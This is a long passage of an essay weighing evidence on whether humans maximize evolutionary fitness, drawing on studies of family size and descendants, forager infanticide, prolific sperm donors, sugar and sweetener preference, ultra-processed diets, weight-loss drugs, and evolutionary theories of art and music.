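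If small families are the better strategy, as the defence claims, people with a moderate number of children should have more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than people with many. Researchers can check this. Children from small families would need to have far more children each to make up the difference. For example, a couple whose five children have 1.8 children each has nine grandchildren. A couple with two children would need each of them to have 4.5 to match that.

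Records from pre-industrial Finland show that the trade-off between the number and quality of children can be real. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow three generations of families who had no modern contraception or health care. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to the mother's fitness, because children from large families were less likely to survive and reproduce. Landowning mothers who had more children also lost more, but their surviving children had larger families themselves, so the fitness gained from each additional birth did not diminish in the same way. Quality therefore mattered most where food and money were short, which suggests that prosperity should increase the fitness gained from having a large family.

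Kaplan, Lancaster and two colleagues tested the defence in a rich country in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995). They interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993 and asked whether a smaller family led to more grandchildren. Men with fewer children had better-educated, higher-earning children. But those children didn't have enough children of their own to make up for having fewer siblings, and the researchers found no intermediate family size that led to the most grandchildren.

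That study stopped at grandchildren, which left open whether having a small family leads to more descendants in later generations. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, using national registers to find all their descendants up to the end of 2009. For each living descendant, they estimated how many more children that person would have and multiplied the number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member. For example, a grandchild who could expect two more children added 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. They summed these values over all living descendants to estimate the cohort member's fitness.

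Small families brought clear social advantages. Cohort members from families with one or two children had better school marks than those from families with seven or more. The difference was a third of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above about 63 per cent of the class. Those from the smaller families were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes, and some of this advantage reached their grandchildren. Families that were already well off benefited most.

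Estimated fitness rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, without levelling off even for the largest families. If the advantages of growing up in a smaller family had made up for having fewer children, fitness would have levelled off or fallen at some point. The cohort averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, but it is less informative than the straight line because it partly reflects arithmetic, since people with more children have more lines of descent to add up.

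In the Swedish data, people who grew up in families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two, after adjusting for social class and other circumstances at birth. So the parents of large families had more children, and those children on average did at least as well reproductively. Perhaps children from large families learn to want large families, or partly inherit the inclination. Either way, the result counts against the defence, which depends on children from small families having higher fitness.

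A couple could not be certain from this study that another baby would bring them more great-grandchildren. The people who had many children may have been those best able to support them, and Sweden has an unusually generous welfare state. But a trade-off strong enough to justify stopping at two should have shown up at least faintly in data on nearly 14,000 people. Goodman and colleagues concluded that modern parents face a conflict between how many descendants they have and how socially successful those descendants are.

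Tekofsky suggested that the benefits might take centuries to appear. A few Dutch families became rich some 400 years ago and still have their money, so rich parents may be giving their descendants a small chance of a very distant benefit. No study of four or five generations can rule this out. In the Swedish cohort, however, the advantage faded quickly. The social position of the cohort members' parents accounted for 11.2 per cent of the variation in the cohort's education, 3.2 per cent in their children's and 1.6 per cent in their grandchildren's. An advantage that shrinks this fast seems unlikely to make up for having three or four fewer children.

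She also said that parents might overestimate how much quality adds to their fitness, which would make them poor maximizers but still maximizers. The corrected-belief test is useful here. If a couple with two children in good schools learned that five children in worse schools would probably give them more great-grandchildren, they would try for a third child if they were maximizers. Most parents would think that having more descendants was not the point of having children.

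Kaplan and colleagues offer a better explanation of why people stop at two. Among hunter-gatherers, wealth was mostly food, and better-fed women conceived again sooner, so more wealth led to more births without anyone planning it. Money in a bank doesn't affect the body in this way. Parents also respond to how much a child gains from training, which made sense when the training was in hunting. In an economy that rewards many years of education, the same response leads parents to invest more in each child and have fewer of them. It also leads young adults to put off having children while they study, find a good job and look for a suitable partner. Some then have fewer children than they wanted because their fertility has declined, so low birth rates aren't entirely chosen. But the two children that so many couples aim for are already well below the number that would be best for their fitness.

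### Family limits before modern contraception

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that people have always had ways of limiting their families, so it is misleading to blame contraception alone for people having fewer children than they could. On the view he criticizes, selection gave people a desire for sex, which led to babies until contraception broke the connection before selection could catch up. The oldest way of limiting families is infanticide, which requires no technology, since a newborn dies if nobody looks after it.

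Sotala takes his evidence from a book on the anthropology of childhood. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, of which 54 ended in infanticide, often because the mother did not yet have a settled partner. Foragers move a lot, and a mother can hardly carry two small children at once. Farmers can put children to work and tend to have more of them.

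A desire for sex was therefore never enough to produce surviving children. Someone also had to want the baby, and Sotala thinks people evolved to weigh that desire against others according to their circumstances. The timing of the fertility decline supports him, since birth rates in Europe were falling well before 1920 and the pill only went on sale in 1960. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 per cent had children or wanted them.

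But the old practices don't show that foragers neglected their fitness. Suppose that a newborn has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and that keeping it would cut its older brother's chance from 80 per cent to 40. The mother can expect 0.7 surviving children if she keeps the baby and 0.8 if she doesn't. Selection could favour the terrible choice of not keeping it, and a fitness maximizer would make that choice. Limiting a family counts against the maximizer hypothesis only where another child would probably have survived and reproduced, as in twentieth-century Sweden.

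A commenter under Sotala's essay agreed that people still have the desires selection gave them, but objected that these desires now produce many fewer children than they used to. He was willing to bet that foragers at least replaced themselves. Sotala accepted that a drive can have different consequences when conditions change. He was mainly objecting to the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from what selection favoured.

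Both of them seem to be right. Sotala's evidence corrects the history by showing that people already had interests other than reproduction, which contraception made much easier and less painful to act on. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to foragers' habits, and Sotala thinks this might explain the smaller families. But a forager with two small children had a good reproductive reason to put off having a third, and a couple with a spare bedroom and a car may feel much the same reluctance without that reason.

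### The best candidates

A few people might be fitness maximizers even if most aren't. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue between Jacob Cannell and the LessWrong user TekhneMakre, Cannell argues that some people optimize strongly for inclusive fitness, as far as a human brain allows. He points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and to some who break the law to do it. TekhneMakre, who disagrees with him about people in general, concedes that these men "mostly / probably" count as examples, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children.

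One of the men they had in mind is Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana who secretly used his own sperm to inseminate patients. DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children. Because he took professional and legal risks and had so many children, he is a serious candidate for a fitness maximizer. But fertility doctors had other ways to increase their fitness. The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on *Deprecated*, observed that none of the doctors he had read about had lobbied or bribed colleagues to use their sperm too. Nor did they seem to have spent any of their considerable savings on having more children, although a few million dollars would have paid for a dozen surrogates. Incompetence can't explain this, because they only had to pay.

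Another commenter wondered whether such a doctor had entered the profession for this purpose or had merely noticed an opportunity once he was there. The answer matters because a maximizer would have started planning as soon as he learned that fertility clinics existed. A doctor who was short of a donor one afternoon, or who found the secret exciting, might have done the same in his own clinic without ever thinking of doing anything elsewhere.

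The most prolific sperm donors come closer to behaving like fitness maximizers. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who had fathered at least 500 children, to stop donating to new parents. He had donated through many clinics and the internet, which let him far exceed the Dutch limit, and he had misled parents about how many children he had. This looks much more like the open-ended search for opportunities expected of a maximizer. Meijer said he wanted to help people who could not have children, but that doesn't easily explain why he misled parents about the number.

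Even so, wanting to father many children is different from wanting to maximize inclusive fitness. A fitness maximizer in Meijer's place would also have urged his brothers and cousins to donate, and valued their children according to how closely they were related to him. He would have earned as much as he could, spent it on surrogates, and avoided publicity, because a court order could stop him from donating. If Meijer did want as many children as possible above everything else, he would be a very rare example of someone who maximizes something close to fitness.

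Cannell's other example was Elon Musk, who has more than a dozen children. He suggested that the brain can steer people toward high fitness without their consciously trying. TekhneMakre agreed that prolific kings and billionaires are evidence that something in people tracks how many offspring they have, but asked how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried. A very rich man with a famous name could probably have thousands of children. Having a dozen or so suggests that he strongly wants children but also has companies to run.

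Parents who plan their lives around their children are more common and more sympathetic. Tekofsky knew people, mostly women, who made every major decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. They chose partners for their health and their promise as parents, and gave up careers that would not fit with a family. But a woman like this who wanted to maximize her fitness would also have applied to donate eggs in her twenties and would encourage her sons to donate sperm. Inclusive fitness covers all of a person's genes equally, but Tekofsky said she didn't care about all of hers equally. Her mediocre eyesight, for instance, was not part of the bloodline she identified with.

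Rob Bensinger, replying to her under Soares's post, proposed a harsher test. Poorer countries tend to have higher birth rates, so perhaps the way to have the most descendants is to raise many poor children with few options in life. He wasn't sure this would work, but a parent who cared only about fitness should find the idea tempting and want to look into it. Such a parent should be just as interested to hear that less happy or less stable children went on to have bigger families. Parents who have devoted their lives to their children are the most likely to be horrified by the suggestion.

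## What does the enjoyment of food show?

Eating is a much simpler decision than having a child. People rarely decide to have a child, and the decision can be hindered by a partner, a lack of money or a nervous temperament, whereas they eat several times a day, mostly as they please. Enjoying good food doesn't by itself count against the idea that people are fitness maximizers, because food is clearly useful for fitness. The informative cases are those in which what people like to eat no longer matches what their bodies need.

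### Sweetness and calories

A gram of fat contains about nine kilocalories and a gram of sugar about four, while most leaves contain little energy that people can use. For foragers who had to walk, dig or climb for every meal, a preference for ripe fruit, honey and marrow provided extra energy, which helped them survive lean months and have more children. Sweetness was therefore a good fitness proxy, meaning something an organism can detect and pursue that was associated with reproductive success in the past. Cats, which live on meat and gain little from detecting sugar, no longer have a working sweet receptor.

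The supply of sweet things has changed much faster than the taste for them. *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100.

Sweet taste is only one of the signals involved. Tan and colleagues let mice choose between bottles of glucose solution and acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener common in diet drinks, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. The mice drank from both at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Mice bred without working sweet receptors made the same switch, although they could taste neither the sugar nor the sweetener.

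The researchers traced the preference to the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the gut to the brainstem. Glucose in the intestine activated some of the nerve's cells, but the sweetener hardly did. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that respond to sugar, the mice still chose either sweet liquid over water but never came to prefer sugar to the sweetener. So the immediate attraction to sweetness and the slower, learned preference for sugar depend on different circuits. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports a similar result for fat, which mice came to prefer to a sweetener within two days.

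The gut circuit seems to respond to the glucose molecule and not to its calories. Tan and colleagues also tried a molecule that resembles glucose but that the body can't use as fuel, and the mice came to prefer that to the sweetener too. So this probably isn't a corrected-belief test, in which the animal loses interest in the sweetener because it finds out that the sweetener contains no energy. But the response to the molecule can't be the whole explanation, because in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* mice showed a much stronger preference for flavours that came with real glucose than for flavours that came with the unusable kind. Some part of the system does respond to usable energy, which makes the system a better guide to calories, but getting more calories isn't the same as having more descendants.

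The role of the vagus nerve is also in dispute. The review *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which animals learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose even after surgeons had cut the nerve below the diaphragm. Most of this work is on mice. Charles Zuker, whose laboratory ran the sugar experiments, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, the medical institute that employs him. He may well be right, but nobody has tested this by silencing these cells in a person.

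Taste seems to matter more for overeating than for learning where to find sugar. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, researchers offered female mice a chocolate ball alongside a high-fat diet. Normal mice ate about 9 kilocalories of chocolate a day, and their total intake rose from 16 to 18 kilocalories. Mice lacking a protein needed to taste sweetness ate 3 kilocalories of chocolate and ate less of the other food, so their total stayed at 13.

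### Foods with no natural equivalent

The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an artificial object can trigger a stronger response in an animal than the real thing does. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, and they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Wild gulls never encountered such rods, so ignoring them would have given chicks no advantage.

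Foods rich in both fat and carbohydrate, such as doughnuts, chocolate and crisps, may be supernormal stimuli for people. Dana Small, a senior Yale researcher on the subject, says in a report by Hathaway (2018) that breast milk is the only natural food high in both. That may be slightly too strong, but the combination is certainly uncommon in wild foods.

In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018), DiFeliceantonio, Coppin, Small and colleagues had people in a brain scanner bid for snacks that were mainly fat, mainly carbohydrate or a mixture. People bid more for the mixtures than for other snacks that had the same calories and that they knew and liked equally well. Brain areas involved in reward also responded more strongly to the mixtures.

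The effect was fairly large. On average, people bid more for mixed snacks than for carbohydrate snacks by 1.10 times the standard deviation of that gap, and more than for fatty snacks by 0.54 times the standard deviation of that gap. If these gaps follow a bell curve, about 86 per cent of people bid more for mixed snacks than for carbohydrate snacks, and about 70 per cent bid more for mixed snacks than for fatty ones.

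Those figures come from *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues, 2021), which reports a repeat of the auction in the United States with 30 people of healthy weight and 30 who were overweight or obese. Each could bid up to five dollars for 120-kilocalorie portions of familiar snacks. The healthy-weight group again bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for carbohydrate snacks, but their bids for the combined snacks and for fatty ones did not differ reliably. In the heavier group, the type of snack made no clear difference. The special appeal of the combination is therefore less certain than the first study suggested, at least where people eat such foods all the time.

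Rats are easier to study because researchers can control everything they eat. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, well-fed rats ate about as much of a mixture of fat and carbohydrate as of potato chips, but they did not eat as much of either ingredient alone. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that rodents with free access to only fat or only carbohydrate keep their weight steady, but quickly gain weight when they have both.

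However, the auctions are awkward evidence about enjoyment, because people bid more for the mixtures without liking them more. So people can want a food more without enjoying it more, much as they can want food without needing it.

### Eating without limits

The same thing happened in the best-known trial of processed food. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 10 men and 10 women in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each participant received mostly ultra-processed food (industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives) for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they served on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. They provided about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little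 as they wanted.

People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, an increase of roughly a fifth. The difference shrank a little with time but was still 459 kilocalories a day in the second week. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one. Yet they rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, and the difference of 4.8 points on a 100-point scale could easily be chance. The trial had only 20 participants, who gave these ratings after their first bite, so it could have missed a modest difference in enjoyment, but it should have detected a large one.

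Participants also ate the processed meals faster. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speed was part of the explanation. In the study, 41 adults in the Netherlands ate two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat slowly and the other with textures they eat quickly. The diets were equally palatable, but people ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the slow one, so how much they ate depended a good deal on how long they had to chew.

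In *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, Louie (2026) warns against blaming processing itself, because the diets in these trials differed in many other ways. In Hall's trial, for example, one menu might offer ravioli where the other offered baked cod. Louie also thinks commentators have made too much of a larger British trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025). In that trial, 55 overweight or obese adults spent eight weeks on each kind of diet, and both diets followed official healthy-eating advice. People lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food. Nobody withdrew during the ultra-processed phase, but 18 per cent withdrew during the minimally processed phase, even though all the meals were free and delivered to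 their homes.

Hall has since run a second trial to find out which features of ultra-processed food make people eat more. This Is Tucson reported preliminary results from the first 18 participants. They ate about 1,000 kilocalories more a day when the ultra-processed food was both very calorie-dense and "hyperpalatable", meaning high in combinations such as fat and sugar. They ate less when the researchers changed those features, even though the food was still ultra-processed.

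People have some ability to regulate what they eat. A re-analysis of Hall's first trial, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, found that on the unprocessed diet people chose plenty of fruit and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57 per cent more than those on the ultra-processed diet but had fewer calories, about 719 kilocalories compared with 830. The re-analysis attributes this to "human nutritional intelligence". If so, this intelligence works well with foods like those our ancestors ate and much less well with foods they never had, as we should expect of an adaptation-executer.

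Still, the trials show more about what controls the size of a meal than about people's ultimate aims. Someone who has agreed to eat freely for two weeks has no particular reason to think about the consequences. A fitness maximizer in Hall's ward might have eaten just as much, especially if nobody had mentioned calories. To learn about people's aims, we need a case in which they know the facts and have time to think.

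### Sweetness without calories

People who buy diet drinks know that the drinks have practically no calories, and that is usually why they choose them. If people wanted sweet things only for energy, and energy only as a means to having descendants, they would have no reason to choose a diet drink over water.

People who know all about sweeteners still pay for them, so they are pursuing the taste, not just unable to stop enjoying it. The pleasure itself may be automatic. In a familiar optical illusion, one line looks longer than another even after you have measured both and found them equal, and a fitness maximizer might likewise go on finding sweeteners pleasant. But a carpenter who has measured the lines cuts the wood by the ruler, not by eye. In the same way, someone who wanted only fitness would disregard the pleasant taste and keep the money.

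Mice with access to both bottles ended up at the one with sugar, but many people who could have either drink, and know which one contains energy, choose the one without it. They keep the sweetness without the energy it evolved to track. *Thou Art Godshatter* claims that a mind concerned only with fitness would never have invented cookies. Such a mind would have had even less reason to invent diet cola.

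A defender of the maximizer hypothesis could argue that calories are now too plentiful, so avoiding them may be good for fitness. That explains why people avoid sugar, but not why they replace it with sweeteners. The defender could also argue that small pleasures may keep people cheerful, and that cheerful people make better partners and parents. This may be partly right, but it implies that people should be willing to drop diet drinks as soon as they find an easier way to stay cheerful. It also implies that they should value a sweet taste only for its effect, as they value an aspirin, and hardly anybody thinks of dessert that way.

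A dollar a day comes to only $14,600 over forty years, which would not pay for raising a child in a rich country. But a fitness maximizer would care about even a small gain, and could give the money to a sister who was hesitating over a third baby. The test works even if sweeteners are harmless, because it only requires that people want the taste when they know it does nothing for them.

Expensive food is a less clear case, since people also go to good restaurants to impress a date or a business partner. But people also eat ice cream alone in front of the television, where there is nobody to impress. They put some effort into private meals too, adding herbs and toasting the bread, when a blander dish would feed them equally well.

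### Does overeating mean fewer children?

Obesity is a less clear example of a drive that has turned against its original function than many people would think. It harms health, but a habit that shortens life may have little effect on fitness, which depends on the number of descendants. Heart disease and diabetes do most of their damage after people have finished having children. A man who dies at 65 instead of 80 loses few chances to become a father, though his grandchildren lose whatever help he would have given.

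Direct experiments don't settle the matter. Louie describes a Danish trial in which 43 young men ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed one for three weeks each. Some hormones that affect sperm production changed, but the decline in sperm quality was not statistically significant. The body also takes longer than three weeks to produce sperm. The processed diet had about twice as much saturated fat and twenty times as much added sugar per calorie as the unprocessed one, so any effect might have come from poor nutrition in general.

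Long-term surveys are more useful. In 2008 Markus Jokela and colleagues published a study of Americans whose weight was recorded in their late teens or early twenties, before most of them had children. By their forties, those who had been obese were less likely to have had a child than those of normal weight, by about 30 per cent for women and 25 per cent for men. Obesity can interfere with ovulation, but the gap was also partly due to the obese participants being less likely to marry, which may reflect how other people treated them as much as their fertility.

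Evidence about milder differences in weight points the other way. Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and colleagues used records from the long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, to find out which traits went with larger families among women past menopause. In 2010 they predicted that, if the pattern continued, the women's female descendants would be on average about two centimetres shorter and one kilogram heavier after ten generations. The predicted change is small, and having children may explain some of the association, since pregnancy itself tends to add weight. Still, the study gives little sign that selection acts against people who enjoy their food.

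Genetic data avoid part of that problem, because having a baby can't change the variants a mother was born with. In 2022, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui reported that among about 400,000 people in Britain, genetic scores associated with better health, education and earnings tended to go with having fewer children. The associations were weak and depend heavily on social conditions, but they show that health is not a reliable measure of fitness.

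Severe obesity early in life probably reduces the number of children people have today. We have no good reason to assume that being a few kilograms overweight does, and in a population with regular famines the extra fat would have been an advantage. So the fact that people eat cake doesn't by itself show that they aren't maximizing fitness. The Efe smokers described earlier are a much stronger example. The diet drink case avoids this problem because it concerns why people want the taste, not what eating does to them.

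### Giving up some of the pleasure

Millions of people now take drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, which reduce appetite by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In a trial of 1,961 obese or overweight adults, published in 2021, those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent on a placebo. In a 2017 study of 30 people with obesity, John Blundell and colleagues found that those taking semaglutide ate 24 per cent less when they could eat freely, and had fewer cravings and less desire for fatty food.

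People who take the drug seem to trade some enjoyment of food for something else, which shows that they don't value that enjoyment above everything. How much pleasure they give up is hard to measure. Some users miss looking forward to dinner. Others are relieved to be rid of "food noise", their term for constant thoughts about eating that they never enjoyed. These users don't sacrifice much, because the drug removes a craving they didn't want.

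People's reasons for taking GLP-1 drugs matter more here. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health research organization, about one adult in eight had taken one. Of these, 38 per cent had taken it only to lose weight, and the rest wholly or partly to treat a condition such as diabetes or heart disease. Like the reasons for quitting smoking, these would make sense for people with almost any aim, so they neither suggest that people are fitness maximizers nor rule it out. A 70-year-old with diabetes has much the same reasons for taking the drug as a 30-year-old with diabetes, but is much less likely to have more children.

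The drugs' effects on fertility are a better test of whether people maximize fitness. Losing weight can restore ovulation, and some women have become pregnant unexpectedly while taking the drugs. A fitness maximizer would consider this one of the drugs' main attractions, but many of these women were trying not to conceive. Official advice is to stop semaglutide at least two months before a planned pregnancy, so a maximizer would also time each course of treatment around her next pregnancy.

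Some women give up some of their enjoyment of food to have a child. Publicly funded fertility treatment in England often has a weight limit, and some women lose weight, with or without drugs, to qualify, so it would be wrong to claim that nobody would ever make such a trade. But these women want a child to bring up. Most will stop treatment after one or two children, and few would take weight-loss injections again to improve a cousin's chances of having a fifth.

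## What does the enjoyment of art show?

The enjoyment of art is more puzzling than the enjoyment of food, because food keeps people alive. In 1871 Darwin wrote that neither the enjoyment of music nor the ability to make it was "of the least use to man in reference to his daily habits". Yet people in every known culture sing, tell stories and decorate things, and they could have spent that time finding food or looking after children.

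The enjoyment of art doesn't by itself show that people aren't fitness maximizers. Art may have helped our ancestors reproduce in some way that is hard to see, and if it still does, a maximizer would also have a reason to spend time on it.

### A by-product of other abilities

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that most art has no function of its own. He compared it to cheesecake, which appeals to people only because they evolved tastes for fat and sugar. According to the National Humanities Center's *The Adaptive Function of Literature and the Other Arts*, he also compared it to pornography and mind-altering drugs. On this view, music happens to excite brain circuits for following speech and recognizing emotional cries, and this produces pleasure but nothing else.

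Taste in pictures offers some support. The artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid commissioned polls in ten countries and painted what each public said it most wanted. The American Scholar's *The Peacock Problem*, a review of Denis Dutton's book *The Art Instinct* (2009), reports that each painting was a landscape with water, trees, people and animals. Ancestors who liked such places would have tended to settle where they could eat and drink, and a painting can trigger the same liking in someone who lives in a flat. But the review mentions a later poll in the Netherlands, where the most wanted picture was abstract. And people who grew up with calendars full of mountain lakes may have asked for pictures like the ones they knew.

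The National Humanities Center's essay argues that art must have been useful because it is universal, children take to it without being pushed, and people have aptitudes that seem made for it. The first two reasons are weak, because the redness of blood is also universal and untaught but isn't itself useful.

The third reason is better, and Tooby and Cosmides (2001) make a good case for it in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*. For years they had used art in their lectures as a standard example of a by-product, but fiction helped change their minds. Animals need accurate information, so we would expect people to lose interest in a report once they know it is false, as they would in a financial newspaper with invented prices. Yet most people would rather read a novel than a textbook. In 1841 six thousand New Yorkers waited at the docks for the last instalment of *The Old Curiosity Shop*, anxious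 about a girl they knew was fictional.

People also respond to fiction selectively. A lion in a film can frighten them, but they stay in their seats. Children everywhere begin to pretend at about eighteen months. Some autistic children of normal intelligence can't pretend, while some children with severe mental disabilities can, so pretending seems to depend on something more specific than general intelligence. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that these patterns arose by accident.

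They may be right about stories, and Pinker makes a partial exception for fiction. But people also need to imagine things that aren't true to plan, or to work out what somebody else wrongly believes. The ability could have evolved for those purposes, and storytellers could then have exploited it. The argument also explains little about music, which is neither true nor false.

### Practice for a growing mind

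Tooby and Cosmides propose that art helps to build the mind. An ability such as language has to develop before it is useful, and much of its development depends on experience. They think such abilities work in two modes. In the functional mode, an ability does its job, as when somebody asks for the salt. In the organizational mode, the ability itself develops, as when a baby babbles. Babbling achieves nothing in the outside world, so selection had to make it enjoyable for its own sake. Children who chase one another practise escaping from predators when none are present, and a reader who puzzles over the characters in a Dostoevsky novel may get better at understanding her own family.

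If this is right, art should appeal most to people who are safe and fed and have nothing urgent to do. It should appeal especially to children, who have more to learn and more time to benefit from what they learn. Both predictions seem broadly true, but the first doesn't help much in choosing between theories, since people would also save art for their spare time if it were a useless pleasure.

More direct tests have given the theory little support. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a short piece of literary fiction made people better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Larger studies failed to repeat the result. These failures don't refute the theory, because a single passage is a poor test of what a childhood full of stories does, but they leave it supported mostly by arguments about design. Tooby and Cosmides also accept that much modern entertainment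 may train nothing, just as a flavour can signal a nutrient the manufacturer has removed.

### A display to mates

Darwin suggested that our ancestors first made music to charm the opposite sex. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to most of the mind's showier abilities, which he called "courtship tools, evolved to attract and entertain sexual partners". Traditions of Conflict's *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art* quotes this passage and disputes it. The usual comparison is with the peacock's tail, which is such a burden that only a healthy bird can grow a splendid one. A peahen that chooses a male with a splendid tail therefore gets healthy chicks. Dutton thought that works of art advertise their makers in a similar way, because producing something with no immediate use takes skill, time and materials.

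Miller supported his theory by counting thousands of jazz albums, rock albums and classical works. Men had produced about ten times as much as women, and their output peaked at around the age of 30. We would expect this pattern if young men made music to attract women, but also if orchestras, record companies and families discouraged women from musical careers, as they did for most of the period.

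If men performed music and women judged it, we might also expect the sexes to hear music differently, as they do in some animals. In tests on 360,009 men and 194,291 women from 208 countries, the sexes differed only slightly in how well they followed melodies and beats and noticed mistuned notes, and neither sex was consistently better. Darwin and Miller can reply that men and women both display and both choose, but that would make Miller's counts harder to explain.

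Experiments on attraction have given the theory more support. In *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited*, participants heard 25 seconds of piano music and then saw a photograph of the supposed performer. Both women and men rated the faces as more desirable as dates than they did without music, and women also rated them as more attractive. But MusicRadar reports that the participants were only 23 male and 35 female psychology students.

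Women can also find musicians attractive for reasons other than their genes, so researchers have looked for changes around ovulation, when a preference for good genes should matter most. In *Do Women Prefer More Complex Music around Ovulation?*, Charlton, Filippi and Fitch (2012) found that women generally preferred complex tunes to simple ones, but that this preference didn't increase around ovulation. In a later experiment, women preferred the composers of more complex music as short-term partners when they were most likely to conceive. There was no such effect for visual artists.

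For evolution, it matters whether artists have had more children, or at least more partners. In 2006 Daniel Nettle and Helen Clegg reported that professional artists and poets in Britain had had more sexual partners than people who did no creative work. With Dorothy Miell, they then surveyed 236 visual artists and reported in 2011 that more successful men had had more partners, while success made no difference for women. These results fit Miller's theory fairly well, but they are about partners, and a man who has many partners and uses reliable contraception may have no children.

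The largest test of the display theory, however, found little support for it. In *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (2015), Mosing, Verweij and colleagues tested how well 10,975 Swedish twins aged 27 to 54 could distinguish pitches, melodies and rhythms. They also asked about the twins' musical achievements on a seven-point scale from no involvement to major recognition as a professional. If the theory were right, the better musicians should have started having sex earlier and had more partners and more children. With one exception, the associations were either too weak to distinguish from chance or in the opposite direction. Men and women with more musical aptitude, for instance, first had sex later than others.

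The exception, which Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All* describes, was that men with greater musical achievements had more children. This may be a fluke, because it was one of sixteen comparisons (two measures of musical ability and four of mating success, for each sex). Mosing and colleagues also compared identical with fraternal twins to test whether the same genes affected both traits. They estimated a genetic correlation of 0.41, but an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up about 19 times in 100 even if the genes didn't overlap at all.

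Twins with more musical aptitude also tended to be more intelligent, and among the men, shared genes explained a good part of this link. A potential partner could therefore learn something about a man's genes from his musical skill, but these musicians don't seem to have gained many partners through it.

The study has weaknesses. *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* points out that most of the study's measures came from surveys with other purposes. Mosing and colleagues suggested that musicians might attract better partners rather than more of them. We also can't infer from Swedish birth rates how many children a good singer had 50,000 years ago. But these results give little support to the idea that musical talent still brings reproductive success.

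Mendoza Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, accepts that art is a costly signal but doubts that it signals good genes. In the research on foragers she discusses, good hunters often father more children than other men, but those children don't survive noticeably better. Children of prestigious men with access to resources do survive better, so women may choose such men for their status and what they can provide. She thinks art similarly displays status and resources, as did the economist Thorstein Veblen, who described over a century ago how the rich buy useless things to show that they can. She also points out that in the survey of visual artists, their success mattered rather than their creativity.

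This seems to explain expensive paintings better than the peacock's tail does. But it explains private pleasure poorly, and so does Miller's theory. Kingsbury (2011), in *(R)evolutionary Aesthetics*, notes that making art and appreciating it may need separate explanations. A woman who listens to Schubert through headphones on the bus isn't displaying anything to anyone. Perhaps audiences evolved to enjoy skill because this helped them choose a mate, but people also enjoy recordings by dead musicians, who can't be their mates.

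### Bonding, lullabies and shows of strength

In 2021, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two papers side by side with opposing theories of music. In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) argue that music brings people closer. A steady beat and a repeated tune make it easy to predict what comes next, so a crowd can sing and move in time. People enjoy succeeding at this and feel closer afterwards. Other primates bond by grooming, which takes a long time for each partner, whereas a song can include a whole group at once.

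Savage and colleagues think people probably invented simple kinds of music first. Genes that helped people make and enjoy music could then spread, just as genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread among peoples who kept cattle. They don't think music has to have one original purpose, any more than eyesight has to be mainly for finding food or avoiding predators.

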